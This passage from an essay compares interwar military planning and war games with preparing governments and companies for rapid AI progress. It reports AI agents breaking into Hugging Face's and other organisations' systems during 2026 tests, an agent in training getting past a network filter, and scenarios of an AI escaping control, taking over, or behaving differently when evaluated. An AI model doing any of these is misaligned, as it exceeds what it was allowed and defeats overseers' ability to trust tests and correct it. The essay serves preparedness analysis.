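The surviving records are also biased, because Japanese officials burned many of their files in August 1945, whereas the Americans preserved thousands of pages about the war games at Newport. Murray says that German generals ran a disinformation campaign after the war to excuse their part in the disaster, and that this encouraged historians to admire German military education. In *US naval strategy and Japan* (Murray, 2014), he writes that he is now far more impressed by the American record of innovation than by the German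 one, which had intrigued him thirty years earlier. The German record looks better than the American one when judged by the battles of 1940, but worse when judged by the whole war.

Luck makes the battles uncertain evidence of good planning. *Midway: Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine* argues that differences in carrier doctrine were fundamental to the American victory there. But Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* notes that later histories stress that the carrier fighting of 1942 was uncertain and often unfavourable. The United States lost four large carriers that year. Historians also disagree on how far the carrier replaced the battleship. The Diplomat's *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater* (2020) reports James FitzSimonds's argument that battleships were still central in the Pacific in 1944 and 1945.

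Germany's success is weaker evidence of good planning than America's because it depended more on luck. If the Americans had lost at Midway, they would still have had a large new carrier fleet by 1944. If the first crossings at Sedan had failed, historians might now describe the panzer divisions as a reckless gamble by an army with too few good troops.

### Predicting or adapting

*Anticipating Contemporary War* (Echevarria, 2011) quotes a lecture, published in 1974, in which Michael Howard drew a different lesson from records like these. Howard was tempted to say that "whatever doctrine the Armed Forces are working on, they have got it wrong", but he thought this did not matter as long as they could "get it right quickly when the moment arrives". In his view, military thinkers in peacetime should keep the doctrine from being too badly wrong.

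Echevarria complains that American officers in the 1990s remembered the last part but forgot the ability to adapt. They assumed that speed, precision and better information could replace numbers, and tried out their ideas with little rigour in workshops and war games. The forces sent to Iraq and Afghanistan did adapt, but he thinks they could have done so while losing far fewer lives and spending much less money.

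Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, turns this view into advice on what to buy in *Driving in the Dark* (2011). He argues that defence planners cannot avoid making long-term predictions and will often get them wrong, so they should prepare for such errors. He advises them to make decisions faster, postpone those that can wait, prefer equipment that can do several jobs, buy more of it for short-term use, and continue to pursue competing approaches.

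Some interwar decisions support him, such as the General Board's choice to build one *Ranger* before committing the rest of its carrier tonnage. The Navy's long-range submarines also proved useful for a task it had not built them for.

The main objection is that a force can adapt only with what it has already built or begun to build. *Essex*, the first of the new carriers, entered service at the end of 1942 because builders had laid its keel in April 1941. After Schweinfurt, the Eighth Air Force had to wait months for enough long-range escorts. Postponing a decision can also do harm, as Britain found with the Ten Year Rule.

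Adapting also takes time, and how much a country gets depends partly on geography. The United States had eight months between Pearl Harbor and its first landing in the Pacific, but France had only three days between the German invasion and the crossing of the Meuse, too few to retrain an army. A country that expects to have so little time has to get more of its doctrine right before the war.

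## Using the record to prepare for AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could soon leave every country with too little time to adapt. They think an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does research speeds up technological progress many times over, is more likely than not this century and may begin within a decade. It could then produce a century of technological change in under ten years.

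MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on growth rates. The number of AI systems that companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year a system needed about a tenth as much computing power to run and the available computing power grew about 2.5 times. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. If AI systems came to do as much research as all human researchers together, and the trends held, they would be doing about 25 times as much a year later. Discoveries do not increase in proportion to research effort, however, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains in fields that need long or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

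They illustrate such a pace by imagining the century after 1925 happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The table shortens some intervals from before and during the Second World War by the same factor.

| Interval | Actual length | At ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Peace settlement to the invasion of Poland | 20 years | 2 years |
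| *Essex*, from keel to service | About 20 months | 2 months |
| Pearl Harbor to the Guadalcanal landing | 8 months | Just over 3 weeks |
| Tarawa to Kwajalein | 10 weeks | 1 week |
| German invasion to the crossing of the Meuse | 3 days | 7 hours |

People would notice the acceleration only because they would still think, learn and negotiate at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

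### What cannot wait for later AI

One could answer that only a single problem needs work now, which is making sure that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, does what people intend. If this fails, the AI takes over and no other preparation matters. If it succeeds, the AI can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some tasks. There is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster. They give four main reasons for not leaving everything until later:

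- **Some dangers come first.** A small group could seize a country with the help of less advanced AI. It would then control any superintelligence that might have removed it.
- **Some opportunities close.** Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons and activity in space, and such rules can last for decades.
- **Institutions are slow.** Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need background knowledge before a crisis starts.
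- **Rivals can bargain more easily before they know who will win.** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of future power to a one-in-five chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

The interwar record most strongly supports the point about slow institutions, since *Essex* entered service at the end of 1942 only because builders had started work on it before Pearl Harbor. It is less encouraging about early agreements. Japan accepted the naval ratios in 1922, when nobody knew who would win a Pacific war, but gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. An early agreement helps only if it still binds the side that later wants to break it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible.

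A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a stronger reply below MacAskill and Moorhouse's announcement of the paper. He objected that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90 per cent and concluded that the only useful preparation is a worldwide ban on building superintelligence.

Moorhouse answered that a danger can outweigh all others without deserving all the effort, because its likelihood and what the effort would achieve also matter. He compared someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60 per cent with someone who puts it at 1 per cent. Other preparations matter in 40 futures out of 100 for the first person and 99 for the second, so the first should value them about 0.4 times as much. Someone who accepts the commenter's 90 per cent should value them only about a tenth as much, and so should give most of them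 a low priority. But a worldwide ban would also need preparation, because inspectors, a treaty and governments willing to sign it would take years to arrange. The commenter has a good case for preparing something different, but his argument gives no reason to wait.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that much of this preparation costs little if the intelligence explosion never comes. This is true of planning. The US Army's War Plans Division had eleven officers in the late 1930s, and their unused plans cost very little. Equipment costs more, and Britain bought 38 million gas masks for gas attacks that never came.

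### Who uses the interwar cases

A few writers have applied the interwar record to AI, mostly to the narrower question of how armed forces should adopt it. In *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* (2023), Daniels argues that the US Navy developed carriers well because it had a particular opponent and theatre in mind, experimented realistically and gave airmen a path to command. He wants the Pentagon likewise to design AI experiments around a possible war with China.

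Daniels also explains where the comparison fails. A carrier has a definite job, whereas AI is useful for tasks as different as navigation, analysing images and managing supplies. He therefore expects separate changes in particular fields, such as cyber operations, rather than one change comparable to the carrier replacing the battleship. Private companies also lead AI development, while the Navy could order its own carriers and decide how to test them.

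ARI's *Midway to Milliseconds*, by the policy analyst Jessica Maksimov, calls for a joint centre for crisis simulation in the Pentagon. She argues that AI will leave commanders less time to decide and will make accidents more likely to start a war. She presents the history more confidently than the evidence allows. She credits war games with shaping the Victory Program, but Wedemeyer based that estimate on available manpower and a supply ratio from the First World War. She also repeats Nimitz's claim that the games had anticipated nearly everything.

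Her account of present problems is more useful. She writes that the Pentagon keeps poor records of its games and has no agreed way to measure whether the games work. Better records might eventually show whether officers who practise AI-driven crises in games handle real ones better.

Neither writer tests whether the interwar lesson carries over to AI, and little or no published work seems to do so. A fair test would have to score organisations on how they planned and experimented before an AI incident, then compare those scores with how well they coped. It would also have to include organisations that prepared carefully and still failed.

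### Plans and exercises so far

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, did for AI something like what the color planners did for war. They described three possible emergencies and asked how the US government would detect and answer each one:

- An AI system escapes its developer's control.
- A foreign power steals a powerful model.
- Users get around a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons.

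In the first scenario by Wasil and colleagues, an AI system makes research at its company ten times faster. Some worried employees would make good informants, but they don't know whom in government to call. Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline with trained staff, auditors inside the companies, written response plans and regular drills. They also listed gaps in preparation, but left the government to run the drills. Running them is probably the most valuable next step, because interwar exercises at sea often exposed faults that games on paper had missed.

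MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose "triggers" that would put a response plan into effect. The one they suggest for the intelligence explosion itself is the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. Such a trigger could stop people from getting used to a danger that grows gradually. But American industrial planners relied on a single trigger, M-Day, and had no plan for the long period of partial mobilization that came before it. Several triggers, each with its own measures, would be safer than one.

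Researchers at RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI are asking which investments would be worth making even if a feared danger never appeared. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with human-level abilities across most tasks. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* gives their common finding that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it begins. This is sound but very general. British radar was the kind of investment the researchers are looking for because it helped against almost any air attack, but finding an equivalent for AI is hard.

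The most detailed plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which its authors call Plan A. The group had earlier written *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, but it presents Plan A as a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, who wrote small parts of it, describes the main steps:

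1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can make.
2. They trace the existing chips, and the planners estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of them.
3. They move the chips to data centres where each side can inspect the other's work.
4. They raise the permitted ability of AI together, then pause in the mid-2030s at the level of the most gifted humans.
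5. They use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Plan A depends heavily on controlling chips. Like the Washington Treaty, it limits something that can be counted, and it has a similar weakness. The treaty limited tonnage, so Japan put effort into torpedoes and night fighting. One critic in the discussion of the plan fears that a researcher will discover a method efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware, so he wants to restrict what researchers may publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that this would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that the plan includes measures to slow progress on better methods, but not the ban on sharing them that the critic wants.

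Plan A has one advantage over the naval ratios. Japan resented a limit of 60 per cent, while Plan A offers China a tie in a race that, according to Plan A, China is losing. Its political assumptions are weaker. Scott Alexander says Plan A has the United States make only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests. The Industrial Mobilization Plan failed partly because it needed laws that Congress was unlikely to pass, and Plan A needs much more from politicians than that. Plan A also has sketched alternatives, including Plan S, which involves a much longer delay. As with the Rainbow plans, this avoids relying on a single guess about what leaders will accept.

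Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest objection to the plan is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so the plan's high costs are unjustified. This is a good reason to delay carrying out the plan, but not to avoid writing it. Scott Alexander borrows the economist Milton Friedman's argument that political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. American planners finished Rainbow 4 within weeks of the German attack in May 1940 partly because they had defined it the year before.

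### Written promises and the pauses of 2026

AI companies have also written down what they would do if their systems became dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

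In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations, during badly configured tests. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in training got past a network filter, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

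Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause and then paused some of its work within about six months, so its written policy was a poor guide to what it would do after an accident. Written rules had some effect at OpenAI. In August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its framework. According to Reuters, OpenAI then stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

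The pauses were partial, and each company decided when to begin. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Outsiders cannot check a company's confidence, so a company could instead publish conditions for stopping and restarting that are as definite as those Captain Johnson set in 1921 for when bombers would threaten ships far out at sea.

### Where the comparison breaks down

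The US Navy held 21 Fleet Problems over 18 years. If an intelligence explosion were three years away, a government would need to run an exercise about every seven weeks to hold as many. This is possible for drills and software tests, which are much cheaper than moving a fleet. But no government could wait twenty years for young officers to rise to command, as Rosen's account of innovation requires. It would have to train the people already in charge, much as the Navy taught Ernest King to fly at 48.

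Planners in 1919 also had better clues about what was coming. Murray considers this perhaps the greatest difference between the interwar years and 2002, when he gave his lectures, because the battles of 1918 had already suggested most of the directions of change. He adds that interwar forces, unlike those of 2002, faced distinct military challenges. He suggests that the years from 1872 to 1914 may be more relevant, because industry was then changing whole societies and nobody understood what this meant for war. The comparison is discouraging because the armies of 1914 fared badly.

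Planners have early examples of some AI dangers but not of others. The break-in at Hugging Face gave them an example of an attack by AI agents, much as the air raids of 1917 had shown what bombers might do. Nobody has seen a superintelligence. Planners also cannot be sure whether their opponent will be a state, a criminal group, a company or the AI itself.

The Orange planners were most reliable when they reasoned from things that would not change, such as the width of the Pacific. People planning for AI have a few similar facts to reason from. Large data centres need a great deal of electricity, few factories can make the best chips, and legislatures take months to pass a law. These facts are less dependable than geography, because better methods could reduce the need for chips.

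Testing may also be harder for AI, because honest umpires are not enough if the system can behave differently when it is being watched. The *Ostfriesland* could not do that. In the first scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, the AI system can tell when it is being evaluated, so its developers cannot trust the results.

Relying on quick adaptation after a mistake also makes sense only if the mistake is survivable. The United States lost the Philippines and recovered. If a superintelligence took control, humanity might have no chance to recover, so preparation for that danger would have to work the first time.

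Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons face similar difficulties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many warn that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead AI research, and that governments disagree about the risks. Chips are easier to control than software, but they emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and a thief can copy a finished AI model.

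Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite such differences because it can provide concepts and warnings about failed methods, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz counts even the finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI as a lesson. This is fair, but it makes the analogy hard to refute, since similarities and differences both count in its favour. A historical comparison deserves more trust when it leads to a specific claim that could turn out to be wrong.

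Some of the works Hatz reviews also point out that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can see how other policies would have turned out. The interwar record allows slightly more comparison, because several countries faced the same new weapons and made different choices. But those countries had about twenty years to choose, and all of them were preparing to fight human opponents.
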